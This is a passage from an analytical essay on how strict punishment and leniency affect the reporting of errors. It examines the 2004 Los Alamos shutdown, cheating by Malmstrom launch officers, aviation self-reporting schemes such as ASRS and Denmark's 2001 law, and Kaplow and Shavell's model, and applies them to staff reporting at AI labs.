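Some staff already had reason to distrust the laboratory's use of discipline. In November 2002 it had fired two investigators after they reported thefts. The Energy Department's inspector general called the dismissals "incomprehensible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud Confirmed at Los Alamos Laboratory*. The university reinstated both men.

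The laboratory also kept losing track of classified disks. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reported that the lab could not account for ten in December 2003, although officials thought staff might have destroyed them without logging it. Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004) mentions another loss in May 2004.

Accidents were probably the greater danger. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists eleven accidents between April 2003 and July 2004. In one, plutonium contaminated two employees during a routine inventory. In another, a mobile crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers.

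### The disks, the laser and the shutdown

On 7 July 2004 the laboratory reported that two classified computer disks were missing from its weapons physics directorate. Nanos told a staff meeting that day that "if you can't keep track of classified materials, you can't work here", according to Route Fifty.

A week later a laser damaged the retina of an undergraduate intern who was not wearing safety glasses. Her supervisor said the laser was off and could not have caused the injury, but had not checked it before she looked into it, the Daily Bruin (2004) reported. The laboratory's investigators blamed inadequate control of the work and failure to follow safety requirements, according to *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 17, 2004*, a memo by Burns and Keilers (2004), two staff members of the federal board that monitors nuclear safety.

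Nanos stopped all work with classified disks and drives on 15 July. The next day he stopped everything else except activities the laboratory considered critical. The energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, had already announced, while people were still searching for the disks, that the investigation showed "widespread disregard of security procedures by laboratory employees" (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry*, 2004).

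Nanos was blunter with his staff. *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) quotes him as saying of the rule-breaking, "I don't care how many people I have to fire to make it stop." He said he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to. *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (Physics Today, 2004) reported that he also spoke of "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them. The laboratory suspended 23 employees while it investigated, 19 over the disks and four over the laser.

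Managers then sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. They rated 341 as low risk, including office work and unclassified computing, and all 341 had permission to resume by 18 August. The more hazardous activities first had to pass a review, and the last of them did not return to normal until May 2005. GAO reports that the reviews found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait.

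In mid-August, news reports citing an FBI investigation suggested that the missing disks had never existed. The laboratory would not confirm this. On 15 September, with outside investigations still open, Nanos announced what would happen to the 23 suspended employees. He had dismissed four, whom Rankin's *Los Alamos closer to reopening* describes as senior scientists and managers, and a fifth would resign or be dismissed. Seven received reprimands, demotions, pay cuts or unpaid suspensions, and one stayed on leave. The other ten returned to work with no finding of wrongdoing. Three of the five departures concerned the disks and two concerned the laser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab*.

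On 28 January 2005, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratory, announced that several investigations had confirmed that the two disks never existed (NNSA 2005). Somebody had entered inventory numbers for them by mistake. According to GAO, the employees responsible later falsified the inventory records to cover up the error.

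NNSA still punished the university for its weak control of classified material and for the safety problems. It cut the university's management fee from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, the largest such reduction it had ever imposed on a national laboratory.

### The case for Nanos

Nanos wrote in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NewsLetter* (2004) that he had acted because of "a pattern of near misses", and the laboratory's figures partly support him. It recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal year 2002. The head of NNSA's local office, who had arrived that April, thought the safety culture was much less rigorous than at other Energy Department sites and agreed with the decision to stop work. A 2001 report to the laboratory's managers had found that staff saw safety and security requirements as an obstacle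 to their science.

Laboratory officials also believed that employees had tried to cover up the laser accident and the problem with the disks. A spokesman told Physics Today that the laboratory had acted swiftly over the disks because it saw wilful disregard of the rules, whereas it had seen earlier security lapses as unintentional. Nanos rightly made the same distinction in his September memo, accepting that honest mistakes would happen even when people followed the rules.

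Nanos was also under great pressure from outside. The government was about to open the university's contract to competitors for the first time, and he told staff that one more stupid act could end the university's role. Joe Barton, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, supported the shutdown and blamed the university's mismanagement for making it necessary, in a statement printed in the committee's *A REVIEW OF SECURITY INITIATIVES AT DOE NUCLEAR FACILITIES* (2005).

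Brad Lee Holian, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, disputed the claim that the laboratory was unusually dangerous. He compared injuries and illnesses per 100 person-years of work and found that from 2000 onwards Los Alamos had a lower rate than comparable Energy Department laboratories and even DuPont, a chemical company known for safety. Holian also said that Los Alamos's record on serious accidents was no worse than that of the other weapons laboratories, but his chart does not show serious accidents separately from other cases.

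Both sets of figures may be correct, because they count different things. The laboratory's 98 incidents included a radiation release and a sewage spill, and nobody adjusted the number for how much work the staff did. Holian's rates do adjust for that, but they leave out near misses, such as a crane nearly killing someone, and they depend on people reporting their injuries. He also suggests that a good safety record indicates care with secrets, but this argument is weak, since a chemist who handles acid carefully may still be careless with disks.

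### Punishment before the facts

People often remember Los Alamos as the laboratory that fired scientists for losing disks that did not exist. When Nanos announced the dismissals, Danielle Brian, who ran a watchdog group that often criticised the laboratory, asked the Los Angeles Times, "If there wasn't anything actually missing, why are people getting fired?"

The falsified records are a good answer to her. Creating two inventory numbers by mistake is human error, and a proportionate response would be to correct the inventory and find out why the system allowed it. Falsifying the records afterwards is deliberate and equally serious whether or not a real disk is missing. Excusing it because nothing was lost would be outcome bias in the employee's favour. A laboratory spokesman said that in every dismissal the infractions "involved more than simply not following the rules". But the laboratory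 did not identify the people it dismissed or explain their cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three who left over the disks had falsified the records.

The laboratory was more careful in handling individuals than Nanos was in his speeches. It put them on paid leave, investigated for two months, and had both an internal board and a university panel review the results before it imposed penalties, broadly in line with Daugherty's requirement to investigate before punishing. It cleared ten people. The laboratory took a risk by acting before the outside investigators had finished, and one of the people dismissed over the laser accident was already preparing an appeal that autumn.

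The shutdown of the whole laboratory is much harder to defend. Los Alamos had about 14,000 employees, and almost none of them were involved with the disks or the laser. Nine days after the disks were reported missing, all employees except those doing critical work had to stop, and the director and the energy secretary had both said publicly that disregard for the rules was common among them. The FBI's finding reached the press about a month later. If Nanos had kept his order of 15 July, which applied only to work with classified media, and also suspended the most hazardous experiments, he would have contained both dangers while investigators looked for the disks. Another option was a series of limited stoppages at individual facilities, which the head of NNSA's local office had discussed with the laboratory, but they had not agreed on a plan by July.

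Nanos could not have known that the disks did not exist, and if they had existed, a thief might have had them. That possibility was a good reason to stop people from using other disks immediately, but not to stop theorists from doing unclassified calculations. The laboratory seemed to recognise this when it let most low-risk work resume within about two weeks. An AI lab that suspects that someone has stolen a model's weights would likewise have good reason to freeze access to the weights within the hour, but little reason to accuse all its researchers of carelessness.

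### Cost, morale and departures

Nobody knows how much the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. The laboratory and NNSA also used different methods. In GAO's example, a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day has resumed all but the most hazardous tenth of its work. The laboratory would count $1,000 a day as shutdown costs, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last activity resumed.

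The true cost probably lies between the two estimates. NNSA acknowledged that its figure was too high, and GAO calculated that the laboratory's figure would have been about $155 million if it had included all the support staff. Neither estimate covers the cost of fixing the 3,047 less urgent problems. The shutdown also delayed an important test for one warhead by at least six months, and some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without their training. Managers at the laboratory and NNSA said that almost every programme had caught up by the end of September 2005.

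The evidence on morale comes mainly from scientists who were willing to talk to reporters. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reports that many of them thought Nanos had overreacted and insulted them. Holian wrote of a climate of blame and "zero tolerance for errors", and feared a chilling effect on the laboratory's science. Nobody seems to have surveyed the staff before and after, but one episode suggests that they had little trust in their managers. When 59 per cent of the laboratory's subscribers to Physics Today did not receive the issue with Holian's article, almost everybody assumed it was deliberate, he said in the magazine's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005). He thought they would have blamed the mailroom a couple of years earlier. The laboratory denied withholding the issue.

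The same article reports that an engineer with 28 years' service retired immediately after a meeting in July 2004 because rumours made him fear for his pension, and that Holian also decided to retire. More employees were asking for advice about retirement, but the shutdown may not have been the cause, since the university's contract was about to expire and many of them were near retirement age. Fears of an exodus seem to have been exaggerated. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) reported that about 95 per cent of employees had responded to job offers from the laboratory's new managers. This is only rough evidence, because a response may be a refusal and the figure leaves out anyone who had already left.

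Nanos announced his resignation in May 2005. Many staff applauded the news on an employees' blog, but the new energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, praised Nanos's "sound business practices" in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary's Statement on Los Alamos Lab Leadership Changes* (2005).

Breaches continued after the shutdown began, and GAO counted at least three serious incidents in which employees had not followed procedures. In June 2005 two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them did not tell managers for seven weeks despite having been in hospital. Either fear of punishment or the indifference to rules that Nanos had complained about would explain the delay. In 2006 classified documents turned up at a contract worker's home, and the university agreed to pay a $2.8 million fine, according to Government Executive's *University of California agrees to Los Alamos fine*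 (2007).

The most useful reform may have been a change in storage, which didn't require punishing anyone. During the shutdown the laboratory reduced its classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000 and moved them into 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. Scientists are much less likely to lose disks kept in a library, and staff should notice a false inventory number within a day or so. The laboratory had begun to reduce its stock before the shutdown, so it could probably have created the libraries without stopping everyone's work.

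### Cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is home to one of three wings that each look after 150 Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The officers who would launch them take classroom tests on their mission and on security procedures. In 2013, agents investigating alleged drug use found test material on the phones of launch officers at the base, according to *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014). Air Force investigators thought the cheating might otherwise never have come to light, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

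The Pentagon's first announcement, in January, implicated 34 officers in cheating, from second lieutenants to captains (*34 ICBM Launch Officers Implicated in Cheating Probe*, 2014). By the end of that month the Air Force had implicated and suspended about half of the base's 183 launch officers, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force brass* (2014). The total had fallen to 79 when the investigation ended in March, according to NPR's *Air Force Roots Out Cheaters In Ranks* (2014). Some officers had cheated, and others had known about it and not reported it.

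The officers cheated to get perfect scores. The pass mark was 90 per cent, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, said none of them had needed the material to reach it. Commanders pressed for perfect scores because they thought promotions depended on them, according to Exchange Monitor's *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL*.

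Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, visited the missile bases soon after the scandal broke. Launch officers repeatedly told her that the need for perfection had created "a climate of undue stress and fear", according to Garamone's *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*. They also said the system could be "very punitive" and treated small errors harshly. James objected that people in training cannot learn unless they are able to make mistakes.

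The investigators' report described pressure and a good deal of hypocrisy from senior officers, who preached integrity and demanded high scores while "tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short. The report said this "blurs the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Wilson said commanders had micromanaged their crews and inspected them relentlessly in the hope of eliminating all human error, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2014).

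The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions at the base and allowed the wing's commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, to resign and retire. It punished nobody above the wing, although its investigators had found fault far up the chain of command. A lieutenant who had cheated could fairly object that the people who set the standard kept their jobs.

The Air Force's main reform was to stop recording test scores. It now records only whether an officer has passed, with the pass mark still at 90 per cent. It also put more emphasis on training and on how crews perform in the field. Wilson began a wider programme to improve the missile force, and a small team of officers separately reviewed how the Air Force trained and evaluated its crews. Both largely agreed with the Malmstrom investigation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

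Pass-fail grading suits the problem Wilson described. An officer who would score 96 per cent no longer gains anything by cheating to reach 100, and the standard of knowledge stays the same. But an officer who expects to score 88 has as much reason to cheat as before. An AI lab could create the same temptation if it promoted only managers whose teams had no late evaluations and no gaps in their logs, because a team with one gap would have a strong reason to fill it in afterwards.

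### Fear, ambition and concealment

Strict standards at Malmstrom clearly did not prevent widespread cheating, and supervisors either missed it or tolerated it until a drug investigation exposed it. It is less certain that fear of punishment caused the cheating. An officer who scored 96 per cent had passed, so he had no failure to hide. He may have wanted promotion, in which case the cause would be badly designed rewards. The two motives are hard to separate in a force where anything less than a perfect score could hold back a career.

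Much of the evidence for fear also comes from launch officers who spoke to James after the scandal broke, and officers under investigation have a reason to blame the system. Wilson's remark about the pass mark supports their account, since people who could pass honestly must have had some other reason to cheat, but it doesn't show what that reason was. The silence of officers who knew about the cheating is closer to unreported breaches at an AI lab than the cheating itself is, and it could have come from loyalty to friends as easily as from fear.

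The false inventory records at Los Alamos raise the same question. Employees turned a harmless clerical error into a serious breach by hiding it, and nobody has published an account of why. They may have been afraid, because missing disks had already become a national scandal at the laboratory. But at least some staff still thought it safe to admit a mistake only months before the shutdown. When they found in March 2004 that someone had destroyed a classified disk without the right paperwork, they reported it properly, according to GAO.

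### The missing comparisons

Neither case has a comparison group, so neither shows how much difference strictness made. Los Alamos had breaches both before and after the shutdown. Nanos may have prevented some accidents, led staff to hide others or changed very little, and it is impossible to say which without knowing what would have happened if he had stopped only the work with disks. The reviews found 430 urgent problems, but that number is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a search on that scale might find hundreds at any large laboratory.

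Holian mentions that two other sites, the Sandia weapons laboratory and the Energy Department's Albuquerque office, had also lost track of classified media within the previous year, without anyone accusing them of a cowboy culture. Tracking accidents, security breaches and self-reports at all three sites for several years would have allowed a better comparison. It would have been imperfect because the sites do different work, but a sharp fall in self-reports at Los Alamos alone would have been good evidence that the crackdown had silenced people.

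The two other missile wings are a natural comparison for Malmstrom. If they had the same tests and the same pressure for perfect scores but much less cheating, something particular to Malmstrom must also have contributed. The comparison still would not show the effects of a more forgiving system, because all three wings belonged to the same demanding force.

Both cases are also famous because they went badly. A strict laboratory rarely attracts a congressional hearing if its staff follow the rules or successfully hide their breaches. Two scandals therefore cannot show how often strictness leads to concealment, or whether lenient institutions do better. The years before the shutdown may be evidence against leniency, if NNSA's local manager was right that Los Alamos had long tolerated people who ignored the rules. To find out how leniency affects reporting, researchers would need to compare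 organisations that do similar work and count the reports they receive, but treat admitted errors differently.

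## Aviation's leniency for people who report their own errors

At Los Alamos and Malmstrom, people hid breaches from strict managers, but nobody knows how many would have come forward under lenient ones. Aviation offers better evidence because its regulators have long promised leniency to people who report their own errors, and Denmark counted the reports before and after it made that promise.

### NASA as go-between

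The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying in the United States and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. In 1975 it set up a programme for voluntary reports of errors and hazards, but few people would confess to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

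NASA calls the result the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Anyone can use it, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form on paper or online. One strip of the form identifies the reporter.
2. NASA screens the report for crimes and accidents. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The names stay on these reports.
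3. With any other report, NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter if they have questions. They then stamp it with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Staff delete everything else that might identify the reporter or anyone the report mentions. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA once they have removed these details.

After the last step, NASA has no name to hand over. The FAA has also promised not to ask for one, and a federal regulation bars it from using the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. According to the FAA, nobody has broken the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. The FAA funds the system, but NASA pays for the director so that the system stays independent, according to NASA slides (2017). Anthropic's anonymous reports, by contrast, go to one of its own executives.

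### When the FAA waives a penalty

NASA's confidentiality covers the report but not the event. If a controller tells the FAA about the same error, the FAA can still act against the pilot. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip and ask for a waiver. The FAA regards a report to NASA as a sign of "a constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent future violations, and it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

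- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found in any enforcement action that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when he or she became aware of it or should have done.

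The FAA may still record that the pilot committed a violation, and that finding rules out another waiver for five years. Reports alone do not count against anyone. A pilot could send NASA twenty reports and still be eligible for a waiver, as long as the FAA had not established a violation by other means.

A pilot who deliberately flies into restricted airspace therefore gets no waiver, however promptly he reports it. A pilot whose honest mistake ends in an accident also gets no waiver, even if another pilot who made the same mistake without an accident gets one. On a just-culture view this is outcome bias, although the FAA has less need to encourage reports of accidents, because the NTSB will investigate them anyway.

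The word "inadvertent" is also a problem. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. At-risk behaviour could easily be classed the same way, since the person chooses a shortcut without seeing the danger. If an AI lab copied the FAA's wording, it might discourage people from reporting the shortcuts it most needs to hear about.

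### Denmark's law of 2001

In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were failing to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. They feared punishment, especially if they were partly to blame, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up. A new law came into force in August 2001, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented at an international conference.

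The law protects people from prosecution and discipline if they report an incident within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report, and the authorities can fine those who do not. Anyone who breaks the promise of confidentiality commits an offence.

Pilots often see a controller's error and must report it too. The pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as the controller also reports the incident. Each therefore has a strong reason to report, because neither can count on the other to stay silent.

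At Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, reports go into a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators give managers a name only if there is evidence of gross negligence, substance abuse or declining competence. Naviair may retrain a controller or withdraw his certification for safety reasons but not as punishment, though a controller who loses his certification may still feel punished.

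Naviair received between 40 and 50 reports of losses of separation in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before, according to a 2004 guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. This roughly threefold increase is a fairer measure than the rise in total reports, from 15 to 980. The earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, while most of the other 930 or so in the first year probably concerned lesser events that the new rules told controllers to report, such as deviations from procedure and equipment failures.

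Pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark. Danish aviation authorities received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About 69 per cent were such reports from pilots, and 24 per cent concerned air traffic control.

It is impossible to say how much of the increase came from leniency. The same law made failure to report punishable, and Naviair also ran a briefing campaign, introduced electronic reporting and set up a department with six investigators to study the reports and tell controllers what they had found. A country that introduced only the duty to report, or only the immunity, would have made the effects easier to separate.

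In the Netherlands, by contrast, the police prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Moxon reported that the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet had abandoned their take-off there in 1998 when they saw a Boeing 747 ahead. Dutch air traffic control described the effect on incident reporting, which FlightGlobal took as evidence that harsh punishment teaches controllers to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, cited the same incident when it warned that prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture. Both air traffic organisations had an interest in protecting their staff from prosecution, but their account fits the Danish one.

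### More openness or more errors

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 106,087 for 2023, or 8,841 a month. According to the ASRS newsletter, *CALLBACK*, the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected more than 2.3 million since it began.

This many people would be unlikely to file reports if they expected the reports to be used against them. But the growth in reports does not show that aviation has become safer, or even that people have become more open about their errors. Reporting online is easier than reporting by post, and companies can now send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. There may also be more errors to report. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports.

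The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If a lab has 100 breaches and staff report 20 per cent of them, managers receive 20 reports. They would receive 40 if staff reported 40 per cent of the breaches, or if breaches doubled and staff still reported 20 per cent.

Danish controllers probably began reporting a larger share of their losses of separation, since they are unlikely to have made three times as many serious errors in a single year. The same reasoning does not work for ASRS, because the amount and type of flying have changed greatly over fifty years.

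Safety organisations sometimes interpret these numbers too generously. GAIN Working Group E called any increase in reports a healthy sign, while the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described a fall in reports to its own programme as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working. The count cannot reveal a problem if organisations treat both a rise and a fall as good news.

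The Air Charter Safety Foundation had been more careful earlier that year. Reports from its members fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offered several explanations, including the end of winter weather, better compliance and a drop in participation. In its annual overview, the foundation also promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

To choose between such explanations, an organisation needs a second count that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Danish investigators already used radar recordings to examine the losses of separation that controllers reported. They could also have searched a sample of recordings from before and after the law for unreported losses. An AI lab could similarly search its access logs for breaches and calculate what share the staff involved had already reported.

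According to *Reporting culture*, by Finland's aviation regulator Traficom, most reports in a healthy reporting culture concern minor events. Naviair did well by that standard, since only about one in twenty of its reports in the first year concerned losses of separation.

Reports improve safety only if somebody acts on them. In Denmark, reports revealed many situations that could have led to an aircraft or vehicle entering a runway by mistake, and the authorities took action. But Denmark's 2003 paper does not say whether these situations became less common afterward.

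### Kaplow and Shavell's model

Denmark offered full immunity for most errors, but a reduced penalty might also persuade people to report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction has to be and how it affects deterrence.

Suppose an employer discovers a hidden breach with probability p and then imposes a sanction of severity S. An employee who hides a breach faces an average sanction of p × S. Reporting it brings a certain sanction, R, that is smaller than S. An employee who cares only about the average sanction will report if R is no greater than p × S.

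Suppose a researcher turns off the logging during an experiment. She thinks the lab has a 5 per cent chance of finding out, and dismissal would cost her $200,000 in lost pay and prospects. Hiding the breach therefore costs her an average of $10,000 (0.05 × $200,000). She will report it if reporting costs her a $6,000 bonus, but not if it leads to a suspension that costs her $50,000.

This discount should encourage few additional breaches. If the lab sets the penalty for reporting at $9,900, the expected cost of a breach falls by only $100, from $10,000. An employee who would gain $5,000 from the shortcut still decides against it, and one who would gain $15,000 still takes it. Only an employee who would gain between $9,900 and $10,000 behaves differently.

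But the lab learns much more. Suppose 100 employees commit this breach every year. Without the discount, the lab catches and dismisses about five of them, which costs those five a total of $1 million, and it never hears about the other 95. With the discount, all 100 report and pay $9,900 each, a total of $990,000, and the lab dismisses no one.

Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in the money an authority saves by not having to investigate people who confess. They mention employers who are more lenient with staff who admit to drug use or theft, which reduces both policing and dismissals.

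A bigger discount for reporting makes deliberate violations more attractive. If the penalty after reporting is only $1,000, everyone still reports, but a shortcut that saves an employee $5,000 becomes worth taking. This matters less for slips, which nobody chooses to make, although a penalty may still encourage people to take precautions. The FAA's condition that a violation be inadvertent therefore makes sense, since a full waiver for deliberate violations would remove much of the deterrent.

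The simplest version of the model depends on several assumptions. People know p, S and R and do not mind risk, investigators never make mistakes, and processing a report costs nothing. Kaplow and Shavell relax most of these:

- People who dislike risk will accept a somewhat larger penalty in return for certainty. A researcher whose visa depends on her job might accept $15,000 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of dismissal.
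- If investigators fail to recognise a fifth of the breaches they examine, the threshold falls from $10,000 to $8,000.
- If handling each report is expensive, the lab may spend more on minor reports than it saves on investigations.

They also explain why many people do not report. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk of discovery or not know they have broken a rule. Others, perhaps including the researcher who turned off the logging, know that their breach is unusually hard to detect. If she puts her risk of discovery at 0.25 per cent rather than 5 per cent, her threshold is only $500. A single penalty for all self-reports will therefore tend to fail to draw reports from the people who are best at hiding their breaches.

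Kaplow and Shavell leave out what an authority can learn from a report, except in a footnote about containing harm such as a toxic spill. For an AI lab, learning may be the main benefit of a report, because one report can expose a fault that would have led twenty other people to make the same error. A lab therefore has reason to set the penalty well below pS and accept some loss of deterrence.

### Detection and trust

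Better detection changes the bargain. If dismissal still costs the employee $200,000, the thresholds are:

| Chance of discovery | Highest penalty at which the employee reports | Discount from dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $198,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| 25% | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 90% | $180,000 | $20,000 |

A lab with poor logs has to offer something close to an amnesty if it wants staff to report their own breaches. With better logs, it can either raise the penalty for people who confess and still receive reports, or keep the penalty low and give staff an even stronger reason to come forward.

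Self-reports do little to reduce the work of detection if the lab has to watch everyone anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police at a roadside, who would have to stay there even if some drivers confessed in advance. Similarly, software that checks every access to a model's weights would have to keep running even if some researchers reported themselves. But a log rarely shows why someone broke a rule, so the lab would still learn something from a report.

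The chance of discovery also changes after the breach. Kaplow and Shavell recommend reducing the penalty a lot for someone who confesses when the authority has little evidence, and only a little when it already has a lot. Denmark's 72-hour reporting deadline and the FAA's 10-day one are a rough way of doing this, because people must decide whether to report before they can be sure whether anyone has noticed.

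By this reasoning, OpenAI did not owe Jasmine Wang a much lighter penalty for reporting that she had opened an executive's email if its logs would have revealed it anyway. But by her account, reporting it did not reduce her penalty at all.

These calculations apply only if the authority keeps its promise. If a lab promises not to punish people who report, but a researcher sees a 10 per cent chance that it will dismiss her anyway, reporting costs her $20,000 on average, twice as much as hiding the breach. She will report only if she thinks the lab is less likely to break its word than to catch her. Where detection is poor, even slight distrust can stop people from reporting, which is a good reason for NASA to return the names and for Denmark to make disclosure an offence.

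An employer can limit its managers' discretion through its own rules. GAIN Working Group E reproduces a policy in which Alaska Airlines promised its staff that it would generally not discipline anyone who took part in an error investigation, even if they had broken procedures. The exceptions included wilful disregard of safety, crime, substance abuse, dishonesty and failure to report promptly, which normally meant within 24 hours. A supervisor needed the agreement of the airline's Safety Division to refuse a report.

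That second opinion was valuable because a supervisor may be angry or may share the blame. Another, less wise exception let the airline discipline someone for a series of errors that showed a lack of care, and the airline defined a series as "anything over one". Managers had discretion over how to apply this, but an employee who had already reported one error would hesitate to report another.

### The FAA's move from penalties to correction

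The FAA's waiver covers only people who have reported to NASA. In 2015 the agency also became more lenient about violations that its own inspectors discover. Under its Compliance Program, an inspector normally responds with counselling, training or a change in procedures if the person or company is willing and able to comply. Inspectors must still refer a case for legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, if the offender failed to complete an earlier correction, or if the law requires it.

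On its *Compliance Program* page, the FAA denies that it is "going easy on compliance" and promises "zero tolerance for intentional or reckless behavior". This policy is stricter than ECRI's scheme for hospitals, in which managers coach a person who knowingly takes a shortcut but believes it is safe.

The FAA has mostly replaced warning letters with counselling and training, but it has continued to punish serious violations. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that Flight Standards, the office that does most of the FAA's safety oversight, closed 4,998 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2012 and 881 in 2019. These totals include mild administrative actions such as warning letters, which fell across the FAA from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Legal actions such as fines and suspensions declined only slightly, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90 in the later years.

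Officials in five of the seven FAA field offices GAO interviewed thought the new approach had improved compliance, and eight of thirteen industry associations and other organisations considered it effective. One association described a pilot who had crossed a runway's holding line by mistake, explained the error to an inspector and asked for more training. The association said that under the old policy the inspector would have suspended his licence, and he might never have received the training. In another case, an airline reported that its staff had often installed the wrong parts. The FAA helped trace some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue, and the airline later reported fewer such errors.

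These examples show what correction can achieve, but the FAA and the airlines both had reasons to praise a policy that made their relationship easier. The FAA had not evaluated whether the programme improved safety. Three of its eight safety offices had started to assess their own use of it, and another three had no plans to, one of them because nobody had told it to. FAA officials pointed to a continuing fall in fatal accidents but admitted that the programme was not solely responsible.

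In May 2025 the FAA showed GAO that it had completed annual assessments for the previous four years, covering questions such as whether people correct the violations that inspectors find. GAO then closed its recommendation. But these were internal assessments of whether the programme met its goals, and they cannot easily show whether it works better than the earlier, more punitive policy. GAO (2004) found that the FAA had not properly evaluated that policy either, so there is no good baseline for comparison.

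The Transportation Department's inspector general found cases where correction had failed. One airline's maintenance provider did not complete required inspections for 20 months, even though FAA inspectors had repeatedly used the new programme's milder measures. For nearly two years, Southwest Airlines flew many aircraft that did not comply with weight and balance rules. The inspector general's report *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety* (2019) examined Allegiant Air after a series of in-flight engine shutdowns and aborted take-offs, and recommended clearer guidance on when repeated violations should lead to enforcement.

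Under the FAA's guidance, inspectors were already supposed to escalate a case if an airline was unwilling or unable to fix a problem, but they did not do so for the missed inspections. A manager at an AI lab who coaches a team about its missing logs could likewise fail to escalate if the team doesn't fix the problem. Setting a date to check the logs again would make it harder to let the problem continue.

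## Punishment and error reporting in hospitals

Denmark and the FAA exclude accidents from their promises of leniency, so aviation offers little evidence on how to treat someone who promptly reports a fatal error. In 2017 the nurse RaDonda Vaught reported such an error at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. She lost her job and her licence, and a jury convicted her of homicide. Many nurses said the case would make people hide mistakes. Researchers have studied that fear in hospitals for three decades, but they have rarely counted how many errors staff report.

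### Vaught's error and the hospital's response

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed and needed a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* uses court documents to describe what happened next. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, not realising that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not come up, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left. Murphey lay in the scanner for up to 30 minutes before anyone noticed that she was not breathing, according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*.

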